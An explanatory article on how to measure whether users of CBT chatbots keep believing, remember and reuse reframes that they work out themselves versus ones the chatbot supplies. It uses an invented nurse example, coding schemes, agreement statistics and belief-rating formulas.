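# Measuring user agency and the uptake of reframes in therapy chatbot studies

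## Cognitive restructuring, and two ways to reach a reframe

Cognitive restructuring is a technique of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on the links between what people think, feel and do. A person examines a distressing thought (the old thought) and arrives at a more balanced one (the reframe). Therapists use the technique especially for depression and anxiety. People also practise it alone, with worksheets, apps and, increasingly, chatbots that run on large language models.

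A chatbot can help with this in two ways. It can ask questions until the user puts a reframe into words (an elicited reframe), or it can write one and offer it to the user (a supplied reframe). The two may have the same wording but affect the user differently, and a study needs some care to find out whether they do.

### The thought record

The usual worksheet for restructuring is the thought record. The NHS's *Thought record*, a British self-help page, has seven prompts in a fixed order: the situation, the feelings it caused, the unhelpful thoughts, the evidence for them, the evidence against them, a more realistic or neutral alternative, and the feelings afterwards. Some versions add ratings. On *Thought Diary 2*, a worksheet from the Centre for Clinical Interventions in Western Australia, people rate their belief in their most distressing thought and the strength of their main emotion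 from 0 to 100, then rate both again at the end.

An invented example shows how the columns work. Near the end of a night shift, a hospital nurse gives a patient his painkiller but records the dose in another patient's chart. The day nurse notices at handover and corrects the entry, and no one is harmed. The first nurse goes home thinking, "I am a danger to my patients." Her thought record might look like this.

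| Column | The nurse's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Situation | I recorded a 5 a.m. dose in the wrong patient's chart. |
| Feelings | Guilt, 80 out of 100 |
| Old thought | "I am a danger to my patients." Belief: 85 out of 100 |
| Evidence for | Someone could have given him a second dose. It is my second charting slip this year. |
| Evidence against | The handover check caught it. In six years no patient has come to harm through a mistake of mine. |
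| Reframe | "I made a charting error at the end of a long shift, and the handover check caught it. I need to slow down when I chart, but one error does not make me a danger to my patients." |
| New ratings | Belief in the old thought: 40. Guilt: 45 |

The reframe still includes the error. According to the instructions for Psychology Tools' *CBT Thought Record*, a worksheet for therapists, the new thought should draw together everything in the earlier columns, and it need not be positive. Waltman (2020) explains in *Rethinking How We Teach Socratic Questioning* that a purely positive thought is brittle if it does not fit the person's life. "I am an excellent nurse" might cheer the nurse up for an evening, but it leaves out the second slip this year, which she knows about.

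### One reframe, two conversations

Suppose the nurse takes the old thought to a chatbot instead of a worksheet. In the first version of this conversation, which is also invented, the chatbot asks what happened to the patient. She types that nothing happened, because the day nurse spotted the mistake. The chatbot asks what else she knows about her work that bears on the thought, and she mentions the six years. It lists her answers in her own words, including the possible second dose, and asks how they fit with the idea that she is a danger to her patients. She then writes the same two sentences that appear in the table's reframe column.

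In the second version, she types the old thought and a few lines about the night, including the handover check and her six years on the ward. The chatbot replies that she may be judging herself as a whole by a single event. It then offers the same two sentences as a more balanced view and asks whether they fit. She says they do and saves them.

The first conversation is an example of Socratic questioning, in which questions lead a person to examine a belief and draw her own conclusion. The chatbot in the second has a didactic style and gives the conclusion directly. A question can also give the conclusion. If the first chatbot had asked, "Isn't it true that one error doesn't make you dangerous?", the nurse would have had nothing left to do but agree. When a therapist makes this mistake and tells the client what she ought to be discovering, Waltman calls it "provided discovery".

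The psychologist Christine Padesky, whose 1993 lecture on the subject therapists still cite, distinguishes the two by their aim. Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, holds that the therapist should guide discovery rather than try to change the client's mind. She divides the work into four stages: questions that gather information, empathic listening, summaries, and questions that prompt the client to analyse what she has gathered and compare it with her original belief. The last question in the nurse's first conversation belongs to the fourth stage and produces the reframe.

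Developers have built chatbots of both kinds. The one in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) only elicits reframes. Its designers instructed it to acknowledge, clarify and guide, but not to write advice or reframes for the user. The language model in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) is also instructed to help people reach a balanced thought in their own words. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite design, in which participants wrote about a recent stressful experience and a model rewrote the whole account in more constructive terms. In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) put a tool on a large mental health website. Its design falls between the other two, because it takes users through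 the steps of restructuring but a language model suggests answers at each step, including reframes.

### Why CBT writers prefer questions

This preference dates from the beginning of cognitive therapy. In their 1979 manual, Aaron Beck and his co-authors told therapists to "use questioning rather than disputation and indoctrination", as quoted in Psychology Tools' *Socratic Method / Socratic Questioning / Socratic Dialogue*. Later writers expect an elicited reframe to be more believable and memorable, and they expect the person who produces it to learn a skill. These predictions rest on different mechanisms, so one could hold while another failed.

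In *An explanation of Guided Discovery in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, Halder points out that a client who hears the therapist's conclusion may keep her doubts to herself, because agreeing is easier than seeming ungrateful or difficult. Questions bring those doubts into the conversation, where she and the therapist can address them. The nurse may politely accept a ready-made reframe while still thinking about the second dose that someone could have given. Waltman, drawing on clinical experience, says that therapists who simply give clients the answer end up giving it again every week because it does not sink in.

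The argument from memory is that people remember what they have worked out better than what they have only heard. Padesky wants therapists to repeat a client's exact words, since a paraphrase forces the client to stop and work out what the therapist meant. She also wants clients to write the summary themselves, preferably by hand, and expects them to feel more ownership of it if they do. She warns that without a written note, clients are likely to forget the most important insights within half an hour of leaving. A chatbot, though, can keep a written record of either kind of reframe. Some of the benefit that therapists see when clients write things down may come from having the note, whoever wrote it.

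CBT is meant to teach clients to act as their own therapists. Halder argues that when the therapist does the interpreting, the therapist also does the cognitive work, and the client may not learn to do it on the next problem even if the interpretation was right. Padesky regards the seven-column thought record, which she developed in the late 1970s, as a Socratic dialogue people can hold with themselves. On that view, the nurse in the first conversation has rehearsed a procedure she can repeat on paper, while the nurse in the second has seen only its result. But the second nurse probably learns something about the procedure too, because people do learn from good examples, and Sharma and colleagues expect a model's suggestions to help users learn the steps as well as complete them.

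Halder also expects questions to provoke less resistance than instructions. In interviews for *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depression*, most patients said the way their therapist asked questions was important. One recalled, "She kind of led me to realize things for myself". The interviews show that patients notice and like this method, but not how the same patients would have fared with a therapist who told them more.

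### The case for supplying the reframe

Many people cannot answer these questions, at least when alone and upset, though everything so far assumes they can. A blank box labelled "balanced thought" does little to help them come up with one. Sharma and colleagues describe unaided restructuring as cognitively demanding and emotionally triggering, since users have to spot the distortions in a thought while it is still upsetting them, and most have never been trained to do this.

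Their field study drew 15,531 participants. About 68% reported that their negative emotion had become less intense, and about 66% that the tool had helped them overcome the thought. Negative emotion fell about 24% more among users who could go back and ask for further suggestions. These results are encouraging for a free tool on a public website, but they come from comparing versions of a tool that suggests reframes, so they don't show what a chatbot that only asked questions would have achieved with the same visitors.

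Supplying a reframe is also quick. Yang and colleagues note that a single rewrite keeps the user on one structured task, whereas a long open conversation can drift off topic or go wrong. They also cite evidence that reframes from language models can reduce negative emotion more than those people write. In their own study of 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, the rewritten account brought most people some relief, although they felt less ownership of it than of what they had written themselves.

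CBT writers accept that questioning has limits. Halder mentions young children and people with dementia, whose thinking may be too concrete for it. Neenan and Dryden, in *Guided discovery*, advise therapists not to persist with unproductive questions when a client would clearly benefit from a direct explanation. The therapist can explain, then return to a Socratic style by asking what the client makes of the proposed solution. A chatbot could similarly offer the nurse a reframe and ask her what is wrong with it. If she then rewrote half of it, the reframe would be partly hers.

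Distress may be a weaker reason to supply a reframe than it seems. *Adapting the Number of Questions Based on Detected Psychological Distress* (Shidara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) describes an animated CBT agent that responds to signs of distress by asking up to 20 more questions before the user composes a balanced thought. Participants who used it finished the session less distressed than those who got a random number of questions. The participants were adults trying a tool meant for daily life, and none received a supplied reframe, so the result provides little evidence about someone in a crisis. It does count against the assumption that a distressed user needs a reframe straight away.

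### What the evidence supported

Padesky had called Socratic questioning a cornerstone of CBT, and British guidance on therapists' competences treated it as essential. Clark and Egan (2015) examined the research behind these claims in *The Socratic Method in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* and found no direct evidence that the method is beneficial in CBT. They did find indirect reasons to think it might be, and called it potentially valuable. They left the question open because the method's benefit had not been tested directly. Part of the difficulty is that therapists mix questions with explanation, homework and much else, so a good result for the whole treatment does not show what any one ingredient contributed.

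In a conference abstract from the same year, Clark, Egan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the role and proposed benefits of the Socratic Method in CBT*, listed five benefits that the literature took for granted:

- less distress from unhelpful thoughts, and less belief in them
- skill in re-evaluating thoughts
- conclusions that are more memorable and convincing
- more engagement and less resistance
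- better results from CBT overall

The 13 expert researchers they surveyed were less positive about the method than the textbooks are, and considered it potentially useful but not essential. The team's first experiments supported the third benefit but did not show that questions changed beliefs more than information did. This was an early sign that the benefits may not occur together.

Later evidence is incomplete. *Socratic Questioning for Therapists and Counselors*, a manual that Waltman co-wrote, claims that Socratic methods bring deeper and more lasting change, and cites a 2015 study of depression by Braun and colleagues. In that study, therapists' use of Socratic questioning predicted symptom change from one session to the next, even after the researchers adjusted for clients' ratings of the relationship. But this is a short interval, and therapists may simply ask more questions when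 a session is already going well. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a review of the research, found no studies of whether patients were better at the end of therapy. Experiments with AI-drafted text can cover even shorter intervals. In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) took their final ratings immediately after participants had read a single message.

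### The end of the session and a week later

The timing of measurement matters because most of the expected advantages of an elicited reframe would appear late. If two nurses made the same error and each had a different one of the invented conversations, both could end the chat with the same reframe, lower their rated belief in the old thought from 85 to 40, and say the chatbot helped. A researcher who measured only at that point would report no difference.

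A week later each of them forgets to pass on a message from a patient's family and thinks, "I let everyone down." The first nurse may ask herself the questions she remembers and find a new reframe, while the second recalls only that the chatbot wrote something kind. Or the second nurse may reread the two sentences she saved, while the first cannot remember what she typed. Ratings from the end of the session cannot distinguish these outcomes because they come before most of the reframe's uptake, which is whether the person keeps believing it, remembers it and uses it. To tell the two conversations apart, a study has to establish who produced the reframe and then measure belief in both the original thought and the reframe, the sense of ownership, recall and reuse, and restructuring skill without the chatbot. Satisfaction, alliance and engagement scores are possible stand-ins for these measures,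 but the study still has to check their value.

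## Establishing who produced the reframe

Researchers usually compare chatbots by their instructions, with one chatbot told to ask questions and another told to offer reframes. But a chatbot told to ask questions may include a reframe in its question, and a user may ignore an offered reframe and write a better one. The name of a condition describes what was intended, so researchers still have to check who produced each reframe.

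A chatbot that asks Socratic questions can also give users the answers. For *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with five mental health professionals on the instructions and sample dialogues for a GPT-4 chatbot. Nineteen users aged 18 to 23 held 95 conversations with it, and four other professionals reviewed the logs. The reviewers liked its Socratic questions, but found that it also gave a user evidence against a distressing thought and ended a question with "right?". One reviewer warned that anxious people often agree with such a question whether they believe it or not. Labelling all 95 conversations "Socratic" would have credited some users with discovering things the chatbot had told them.

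Errors like this make a real difference look smaller. Suppose an elicited reframe raises anyone's score on a later test by ten points more than a supplied one would. If 30% of the questioning group received a supplied reframe, and 20% of the other group wrote their own, the two groups will differ by only (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) × 10 = 5 points. Re-sorting participants by who actually produced their reframe would make the groups no longer comparable, because people who write their own when they could have accepted one may be calmer or more practised than the rest. It is safer to compare the original groups and use the check on source to judge how much they differed in who produced the reframe.

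### From elicited to supplied

Establishing who produced a reframe requires identifying who first stated the idea and who put it into words. Reframes range from elicited, where the user does both, to supplied, where the chatbot does both. A sample therapy dialogue in HuffPost is near the elicited end. The therapist asks how the client might rephrase a negative belief given what has just come up, and the client answers that the job is going well overall and only a small part of it causes trouble. The therapist's request contains no conclusion, though it does steer the client towards particular information.

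Many chatbot conversations fall somewhere in between. The leading question from the previous section, "Isn't it true that one error doesn't make you dangerous?", left the nurse nothing to add but her agreement. One way to spot such a question is to cover up the user's replies and check whether the reframe still appears in the chatbot's lines, as it does here. It would not appear after "What happened to the patient?", because only the nurse knew the answer. Even that question influences the reframe somewhat, since the chatbot chose which evidence to bring up, but much less than stating the conclusion does.

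Sometimes the client doesn't even agree with the reframe. Reviewers in Wang and colleagues' study noticed that the chatbot treated "maybe" as a yes, although a client who says "maybe" is often closer to no. If the nurse answers the leading question with "maybe", the chatbot has stated a reframe that she hasn't yet accepted.

A user who picks one of three suggested reframes makes a decision, even though the model wrote all three. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a student whose research project has failed. One suggestion treats the failure as experience for future projects, another treats it as a single step in the PhD, and the third says the student could still finish with hard work. A reframe chosen this way belongs close to the supplied end of the scale, but a study should record the choice separately, because a user who sees only one suggestion has less say in the result.

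The number of words changed in an edited suggestion is a poor guide to how much the user contributed. Suppose a chatbot offers the nurse "One error does not make me a danger to my patients", and she changes it to "Two errors in a year do not make me a danger to my patients." The edit is short, but it adds the earlier error, which the suggestion left out and which might otherwise have given her a reason to doubt it. If she had only changed "error" to "mistake", the idea would still be entirely the chatbot's.

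Or she might read the suggestion and then write, "I'm still a safe nurse, even though I slipped up." She has now put the chatbot's idea into her own words. That takes some work, which might help her remember the idea even though she didn't think of it. It isn't obvious whether the effects would be closer to those of an elicited reframe or a supplied one, and a study that records only those two categories can't test this.

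In the last case, the dialogue contains both questions and answers, but no user took part in it. Goel, Daheim and Gurevych (2024), in *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting*, wanted to train models to rewrite negative thoughts. They gave GPT-4 a thought and its finished reframe and had it write a Socratic dialogue leading from one to the other, including the person's answers. They then trained smaller models to produce such a dialogue before each reframe. Two computer science graduate students compared reframes in pairs, and more than 65% of the time they preferred those from one of these models to those from the same model trained without the dialogues.

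Writing out the questions may well help a model produce a better reframe, but the person who receives that reframe has not answered any of them. In one of the sample dialogues, an unemployed person begins with "I am a failure" and comes to see themselves as facing a tough time but "not a complete failure". GPT-4 already had that reframe before it wrote the first question. The reframe is therefore fully supplied by the definition used here, even though the dialogue looks Socratic.

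### Coding the nurse's conversations

Coders can place a real conversation on this scale by splitting the final reframe into separate ideas and going through the transcript turn by turn. For each idea, they record who stated it first and who wrote the version used in the reframe. The nurse's two sentences contain four ideas. In the invented conversations from the previous section, where the chatbot either asked questions or offered the reframe, the codes might look like this.

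| Idea in the reframe | Chatbot asked questions | Chatbot offered the reframe |
|---|---|---|
| I made a charting error at the end of a long shift | Nurse stated it, nurse worded it | Nurse stated it, chatbot worded it |
| The handover check caught it | Nurse stated it, nurse worded it | Nurse stated it, chatbot worded it |
| I need to slow down when I chart | Nurse stated it, nurse worded it | Chatbot stated it, chatbot worded it |
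| One error does not make me a danger to my patients | Nurse stated it, nurse worded it | Chatbot stated it, chatbot worded it |

Even the supplied reframe is partly the nurse's, because the chatbot built it from what she had typed. But crediting her with two of the four ideas overstates her part. Both are facts about the night that she knew while she still believed she was a danger to her patients. The idea in the last row is the one that answers that belief, and the chatbot stated it first. Coders should therefore record the source of the conclusion separately from the source of the supporting facts.

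Two careful coders could disagree about that last row even when the chatbot only asked questions. Just before the nurse wrote her reframe, the chatbot listed her answers and asked how they fit with the idea that she is a danger to her patients. One coder might credit the nurse, since nobody had stated the conclusion before she did. Another might argue that people rarely ask how facts fit with an idea unless they suspect a mismatch, and code the conclusion as shared. The coders could settle this with a written rule, such as that a question states an idea only if a plain "yes" would affirm it. Under this rule the nurse gets the credit, because "yes" doesn't answer a "how" question. The chatbot gets the credit for the idea in the leading question about whether one error makes her dangerous.

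Other disagreements are harder to settle. In a third hypothetical conversation, the chatbot remarks that the nurse may be judging herself as a whole by a single event, then asks her to write her own reframe. She writes that one error does not make her a danger. One coder could decide that the chatbot's remark already contained this conclusion in general terms, while another could see only a comment on a habit of thinking, which the nurse then had to apply to her own case. Many restructuring tools name thinking errors before they ask for a reframe, so this decision could change where a large part of a study's transcripts fall on the scale. The researchers could code such cases under both a strict and a loose rule and report whether their results depend on the choice.

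Researchers check a coding scheme by having two people apply it separately to the same transcripts. The percentage of agreement can be misleading if most of the cases are alike. Suppose two coders judge who first stated the conclusion in 100 transcripts. Both credit the user in 76 and the chatbot in 6, and they split on the other 18, nine each way. They agree on 82% of the transcripts, but each coder credits the user in 85, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%.

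Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders reached. Here it is (0.82 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.29, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The coders agreed on only six of the 24 transcripts in which at least one of them credited the chatbot. Those 24 are the cases the researchers need to catch, so the low kappa reflects a real problem.

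In the study by Wang and colleagues, more than one reviewer read some of the conversations, and reviewers who disagreed returned to the transcript to reconcile their views. This is a sensible way to understand what goes wrong in a conversation. But researchers measuring who produced a reframe also need to report how much the coders agreed before discussing their codes, because a consensus can hide how doubtful many of the codes were.

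### Text overlap and accepted suggestions

Hand coding is slow, and a popular chatbot can produce thousands of transcripts. If the chatbot makes explicit suggestions, a program can sort the final reframes into those that copy a suggestion exactly, those that edit one, and those that users wrote from scratch. It should also count refusals. In Wang and colleagues' logs, for example, the chatbot suggested that a user who had forgotten a friend's birthday explain the lapse, and the user objected that this would be rude.

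For edited suggestions, researchers can also measure text overlap, for example as the share of words in the final reframe that also appear, in the same order, in the suggestion. The nurse's sentence about two errors in a year has 14 words, and eight of them match the suggestion she edited, so the overlap is 57%. Her sentence about still being a safe nurse has ten words, of which only "a" matches, so the overlap is 10%. By this measure, the second sentence looks far more like her own work, even though its idea came from the chatbot. The first looks more like a copy, but she added something important to it. Someone still has to check the content, because overlap only measures wording.

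A measure of overlap also needs a baseline, because two people who respond to the same thought will use some of the same words. *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton et al., 2023) compared a model's reframes with ones that mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students had written for the same thoughts. The comparison used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared sequences of words. The paper's own model scored 27.8, although it had not seen the reframes in the test. An overlap of that size between a user's reframe and a suggestion would therefore be weak evidence of copying.

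Some of the shared words come from the old thought. Goel and colleagues used BLEU to compare old thoughts with their reframes, and their models scored about 16 on stressed tweets but about 75 on thoughts that crowdworkers had written. In material like the crowdworkers' thoughts, most of a reframe may repeat the old thought, and those repeated words can't show whether the user borrowed from the chatbot.

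A program can partly solve this by ignoring any words that the user typed before the chatbot did. This is especially important for a chatbot that follows Padesky and summarises in the client's own words, as the one that asked the nurse questions did. Her reframe will resemble its summary, so a program that compares only those two texts could label the reframe as copied. A chatbot can also introduce words that the user then adopts. One of the reviewers for Wang and colleagues objected when the chatbot's summary changed a user's "embarrassed" to "tough". If that user had gone on to write about having a tough time, the word would have been the chatbot's.

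Each side's share of the words is an even rougher guide to who produced the reframe. In that study, the chatbot wrote 23,542 words and its users wrote 8,924, a little over a quarter of the total. But a chatbot can write a lot of explanation and encouragement and still leave the reframe to the user, or it can write very little and supply the reframe in one line.

### Choosing and editing in two field studies

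The two field studies by Sharma's group, both on the website of the charity Mental Health America, show how much a user's role can vary when a model writes the suggestions. In the earlier study, 2,067 participants typed in a distressing thought and the situation behind it, and the model wrote the reframes. In one part, participants saw several reframes and picked the one they found most relatable, helpful and memorable. In another, they saw a single reframe and rated it from 1 to 5 on each of those qualities.

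The researchers varied the reframes to find out what people liked. Participants chose highly empathic reframes more often than less empathic ones (39.7% against 25.5%). They also preferred reframes that were specific to their situation, and liked very positive ones less. When participants saw only one reframe, they rated the most specific as more helpful than the least specific (3.42 against 3.12) and more memorable. These findings are useful for writing a reframe for someone else, but the model wrote all the reframes that participants rated, so the comparisons don't include one that a user had worked out alone.

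The later study, with 15,531 participants, gave users more to do. Sharma and colleagues showed each user three suggested reframes, and the user could start from one or write their own. Users could then edit the text or ask for more suggestions, for instance to make the reframe more supportive or add a next step. They could copy the new suggestions, add them to the draft, replace the draft with them or only take inspiration from them. One tool therefore covered most of the scale, from reframes that users accepted unchanged to ones they wrote without help.

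Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with four statements, one per outcome, from 1 to 5. Among the 1,922 people in the main analysis, the average was 3.84 for believing the reframe, 3.33 for its having helped, 3.52 for expecting to remember it, and 3.39 for having learned how to deal with future negative thoughts. The first statement read "I believe in the reframe I came with", presumably meaning "came up with". Participants rated this statement whether they had written their own reframe or copied a suggestion word for word. Of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 64% left before the final survey, so the averages leave them out.

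The main results do not separate copied, edited and self-written reframes. The closest comparison is a randomised trial in which half the participants could ask for the extra suggestions. Having this option led to a larger fall in negative emotion (see the previous section) but made no significant difference to the four ratings. Among those who had the option, the 38.6% who used it gave higher ratings for learning than those who did not (3.45 against 3.29), but they chose to use it, so they may have been more interested from the start. Asking for another suggestion also gives the user more control over the work while the model writes more of it, so the result can't show whether people do better with elicited or supplied reframes.

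The researchers warned that a tool which does the restructuring for users, and takes away their "productive struggle", probably won't teach them much. Logs from a tool like this one would allow a first look at whether that happens, since a program could compare each final reframe with the suggestions its user had seen. But because users who wrote their own reframes would have chosen to, it would take a randomised study to confirm that writing them caused any difference in ratings.

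### What ratings of Socratic questioning cover

Psychotherapy researchers have been rating recorded sessions for much longer, but many of their scales look at only one side of the conversation. For example, the 2015 study by Braun and colleagues followed 55 adults with depression through a 16-week course of cognitive therapy. Observers rated the therapists' use of Socratic questioning in the first three sessions, and the researchers compared each patient's sessions with one another. According to Oldt (2015), in *Socratic questioning improves depressive symptoms regardless of therapeutic relationship*, a one-standard-deviation increase in questioning predicted a score 1.51 points lower on the Beck Depression Inventory (range 0 to 63) at the next session.

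This is a modest change, though it comes from a single step between sessions. Comparing patients with themselves also rules out some explanations, such as that the more Socratic therapists had easier patients. But the observers rated the therapist's questions, not who produced the reframe. A therapist could ask excellent open questions for half an hour, then announce the conclusion, and still get a high rating. Another could get a low rating for a clumsy question even though the client found a reframe on their own.

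Goel and colleagues unintentionally show that a conversation can score well on Socratic questioning without a client in it. They took the scale that Braun's team had used and kept the three of its five items that suited written text, which cover how open-ended the questions are and how well they fit the context and the situation. Three computer science graduate students used these items to rate 100 of the dialogues that GPT-4 had written, and gave them good scores.

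The questions were also hard to judge. The students' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.601 for Socratic questioning and 0.806 for how helpful the dialogues seemed. Goel and colleagues note that psychologists have reported similar agreement for the scale. If raters find it hard to agree on whether a question is Socratic, researchers should not assume they will easily agree on who first had an idea.

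Raters who use the newer *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale Manual* (2023) examine the therapist's method in more detail, judging how competently the therapist carries out each of Padesky's four stages. The last stage, in which the client draws everything together, comes closest to the moment when a reframe appears, but the score is still for the therapist's skill. A researcher would also have to code the client's answers to find out what the client contributed.

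Looking at both sides also matters in practice, because the therapist's lines alone may be a poor guide to how patients will do. The systematic review *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* gathered eight studies that linked what therapists said to patients' symptoms, and found both positive and negative correlations. The studies covered various kinds of statement, so they don't establish the effect of questions in particular.

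Two later papers from Braun's research group focus on the client. Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021) examined which clients benefit most from Socratic questioning, again in 55 adults with depression. The matching sample size suggests that these were the same patients. If so, the paper adds detail to the 2015 result but does not repeat it in a new sample. *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction* (Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that cognitive change is a mediator, meaning that Socratic questions change how clients think and that this change reduces their symptoms.

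This is closer to the reframe, because it concerns the client's thinking as well as the therapist's technique. But a client can also change her mind after a good explanation. If the nurse stopped believing that she was a danger to her patients, and felt better as a result, the change in her belief would be a mediator whether she or the chatbot had written the reframe.

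## Belief in the old thought and in the reframe

Researchers usually measure how much a person believes a reframe with a rating like the one on the nurse's thought record, which runs from 0 (no belief) to 100 (complete belief). The nurse rated only her old thought, and her belief in it fell from 85 to 40, but she could also have rated her reframe.

The two ratings need not add up to 100. The nurse might give the reframe 90 and still give the old thought 60, because most of the reframe consists of things she never doubted. If researchers asked only about the reframe, they would record a strong belief and could miss that she still goes to work afraid of hurting a patient. They can reduce this problem by asking only about the reframe's conclusion, but that conclusion isn't the exact opposite of the old thought. She could accept that one error does not make her a danger while suspecting that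 two in a year do.

The old thought also has to keep the same wording each time the user rates it. Chatbots tend to rephrase what users type, so a user who first rates "I am a danger to my patients" may end up rating "I made a dangerous mistake." If she rates the milder version lower, the drop may reflect the new wording rather than a change in her belief. A study can avoid this by storing the thought in the user's words and showing her that text for every rating.

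### A reframe with no baseline

Belief in the reframe isn't a fair way to compare a chatbot that asks questions with one that supplies the answer, because only a supplied reframe can be rated before the conversation starts. Researchers could show the nurse a supplied reframe, get a rating of 55, and get another of 80 after she has discussed it with the chatbot, for a gain of 25 points. If she instead reaches a reframe by answering questions, she may also rate it at 80 when she finishes, but she has no earlier rating because she hadn't thought of it yet. She might have given it 30 at the start, or 75. Asking her afterwards what she would have said is little help, since she would be guessing at an earlier state of mind when she already knows the reframe.

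Some users in the questioning group will also give up without finding a reframe. They have nothing to rate, so the group's average covers only the people for whom questioning worked. Everyone in the other group receives a reframe, including the people it doesn't help, so the comparison makes questioning look better than it is.

One remedy is to use belief in the old thought as the common measure. Everyone brings an old thought to the session, so everyone has a baseline, and people who never reach a reframe stay in the analysis. But belief in the old thought can fall for reasons unrelated to the reframe, for instance because the nurse has calmed down. Asking about belief in the reframe at the end of the session and again later is therefore still useful. Most people in both groups have a reframe by then, so researchers can at least see whether belief in it lasts.

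The other remedy is to have everyone rate the same set of candidate reframes before and after the session. For thoughts about mistakes at work, the set might include "Checks exist because everyone makes errors" and "A mistake tells me what to change, not what kind of person I am." If the nurse later writes something close to one of these, her first rating of it can be used as an approximate baseline.

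But she has read possible answers before the chatbot asks her for one, so if she writes one of them, it's unclear whether she produced it herself. Researchers could collect the ratings several days earlier and mix the candidates with unrelated statements. They could also leave a random half of the participants out of this step to see whether it alters the results. Researchers who use a fixed set also can't anticipate personal evidence, such as the nurse's six years without harming a patient. For most studies, belief in the old thought is the better main measure, with the candidates as a supplement.

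### How much of the change lasts

With three ratings of the old thought, a study can calculate how much of the initial change is still there at follow-up:

retained change = (baseline − follow-up) / (baseline − end of session)

A result of 1 means the whole fall in belief lasted, and 0 means belief returned to its starting level. The invented ratings below are for two nurses who start at the same level.

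| | Baseline | End of session | One week later | Retained change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited reframe | 85 | 50 | 55 | 30 / 35 = 0.86 |
| Supplied reframe | 85 | 40 | 70 | 15 / 45 = 0.33 |

On the day of the session, the supplied reframe looks better by ten points, but a week later the elicited reframe looks better by 15. A study that stopped at the end of the session would have led us to recommend the wrong chatbot. *Socratic Questioning for Therapists and Counselors* says that Socratic methods change thinking more lastingly than "simply providing a reframe". If this is right, we would expect a pattern like this one.

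The ratio stops making sense when belief barely changes during the session. A user whose ratings go 85, 83, 78 has a retained change of 7 / 2 = 3.5. If a user stays at 85 until the end of the session, the ratio is undefined because the calculation would divide by zero. If belief rises at first and then falls, as in 85, 90, 80, the result is −1, even though the user believes the old thought less than at the start. People also don't always give the same number when they answer the same question again, so an initial change of a few points may just be noise.

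Extreme values like these can distort an average. If nine users each retain half of their change and a tenth has a ratio of 3.5, the mean is 0.8, which describes none of them. Averaging the ratings first and then calculating one ratio for each group is safer. Dropping everyone whose belief hardly moved would make the groups no longer comparable if one chatbot moved fewer people than the other.

The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the change. Ratings of 85, 80 and 80 give a perfect 1, while 85, 30 and 50 give only 0.64, even though the person who ended at 50 moved much further from the old thought. The main analysis should therefore compare the follow-up ratings of everyone in the two groups, adjusted for baseline. Retained change is a useful addition because it shows how each group reached its follow-up ratings.

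### What else can move a rating

People may report more change than they feel because they want to please the chatbot or the researchers behind it. If they do this at the end of the chat but not at follow-up, their retained change will look too low. Suppose the nurse with the supplied reframe really believed the old thought at 60 when the chat ended, but answered 40 because the chatbot had been kind to her. A week later, with no chatbot on the screen, she gives an honest 70. Her retained change comes out at 15 / 45, or 0.33, when her true beliefs would give 15 / 25, or 0.6. Of the 30 points of change she seems to have lost during the week, 20 came from her inaccurate answer at the end of the chat.

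If people are more inclined to be polite about a reframe someone has given them, this error will make supplied reframes seem to fade faster than they do. Researchers can ask for the rating on a separate page and tell users that the chatbot won't see it. They can also ask about a second distressing thought that the conversation didn't address. If the nurse's belief that she is bad with money also falls by ten points, something other than the reframe is affecting her ratings, such as a better mood or a wish to seem improved.

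A person can also agree with a reframe without feeling that it is true. Patients in *The use of EMDR in positive verbal material* rated how much they believed they had certain positive traits and how emotionally intense those traits were for them. They did this before and after a session of EMDR, a trauma treatment in which people recall a painful memory while making eye movements. Their belief in the traits went up, but the emotional intensity did not change significantly.

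This part of the study had no comparison group, so belief might have risen anyway. A positive trait is also not the same as a reframe. Still, the result is a reason for a chatbot study to ask the nurse separately how true the reframe seems when she thinks it through and how true it feels right now. A supplied reframe that answers her objections well might score higher on the first question than on the second.

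Selection is harder to deal with. When people produce their own reframes, they tend to choose ones they already half believe. The nurse is unlikely to write "I am an excellent nurse" when she has just misplaced a dose in a chart, but a chatbot might suggest it. Elicited reframes may therefore get higher belief ratings because users picked thoughts that were easier to believe, even if working them out did nothing to increase belief.

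A therapist might see this as a good reason to ask questions, since the client knows better than anyone what she can accept. That may be true, and someone who is only choosing between two chatbots hardly needs to know why one of them works, but the reason matters for the claim that producing a thought makes people believe it. A reframe that is easy to accept may also do little to weaken belief in the old thought. The nurse would give "I should slow down when I chart" a high rating even on days when she is sure she is a danger to her patients.

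### Questions against information

*The impact of information presentation style on belief change* (Harrison, Clark and colleagues, 2019) comes close to comparing questions with answers as ways to change a belief. The researchers recruited 69 people online and tried to weaken a common irrational belief in 15 minutes. One group went through a simplified version of the Socratic method, another received the information directly, and a control group read something irrelevant. The researchers measured belief before and after, along with related anxiety and behaviour.

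Belief changed significantly in all three groups, including the one that read unrelated material. The change was significantly greater after the Socratic version than after the unrelated reading, but the change after direct information was not. The Socratic and direct-information groups did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that questions work better than information.

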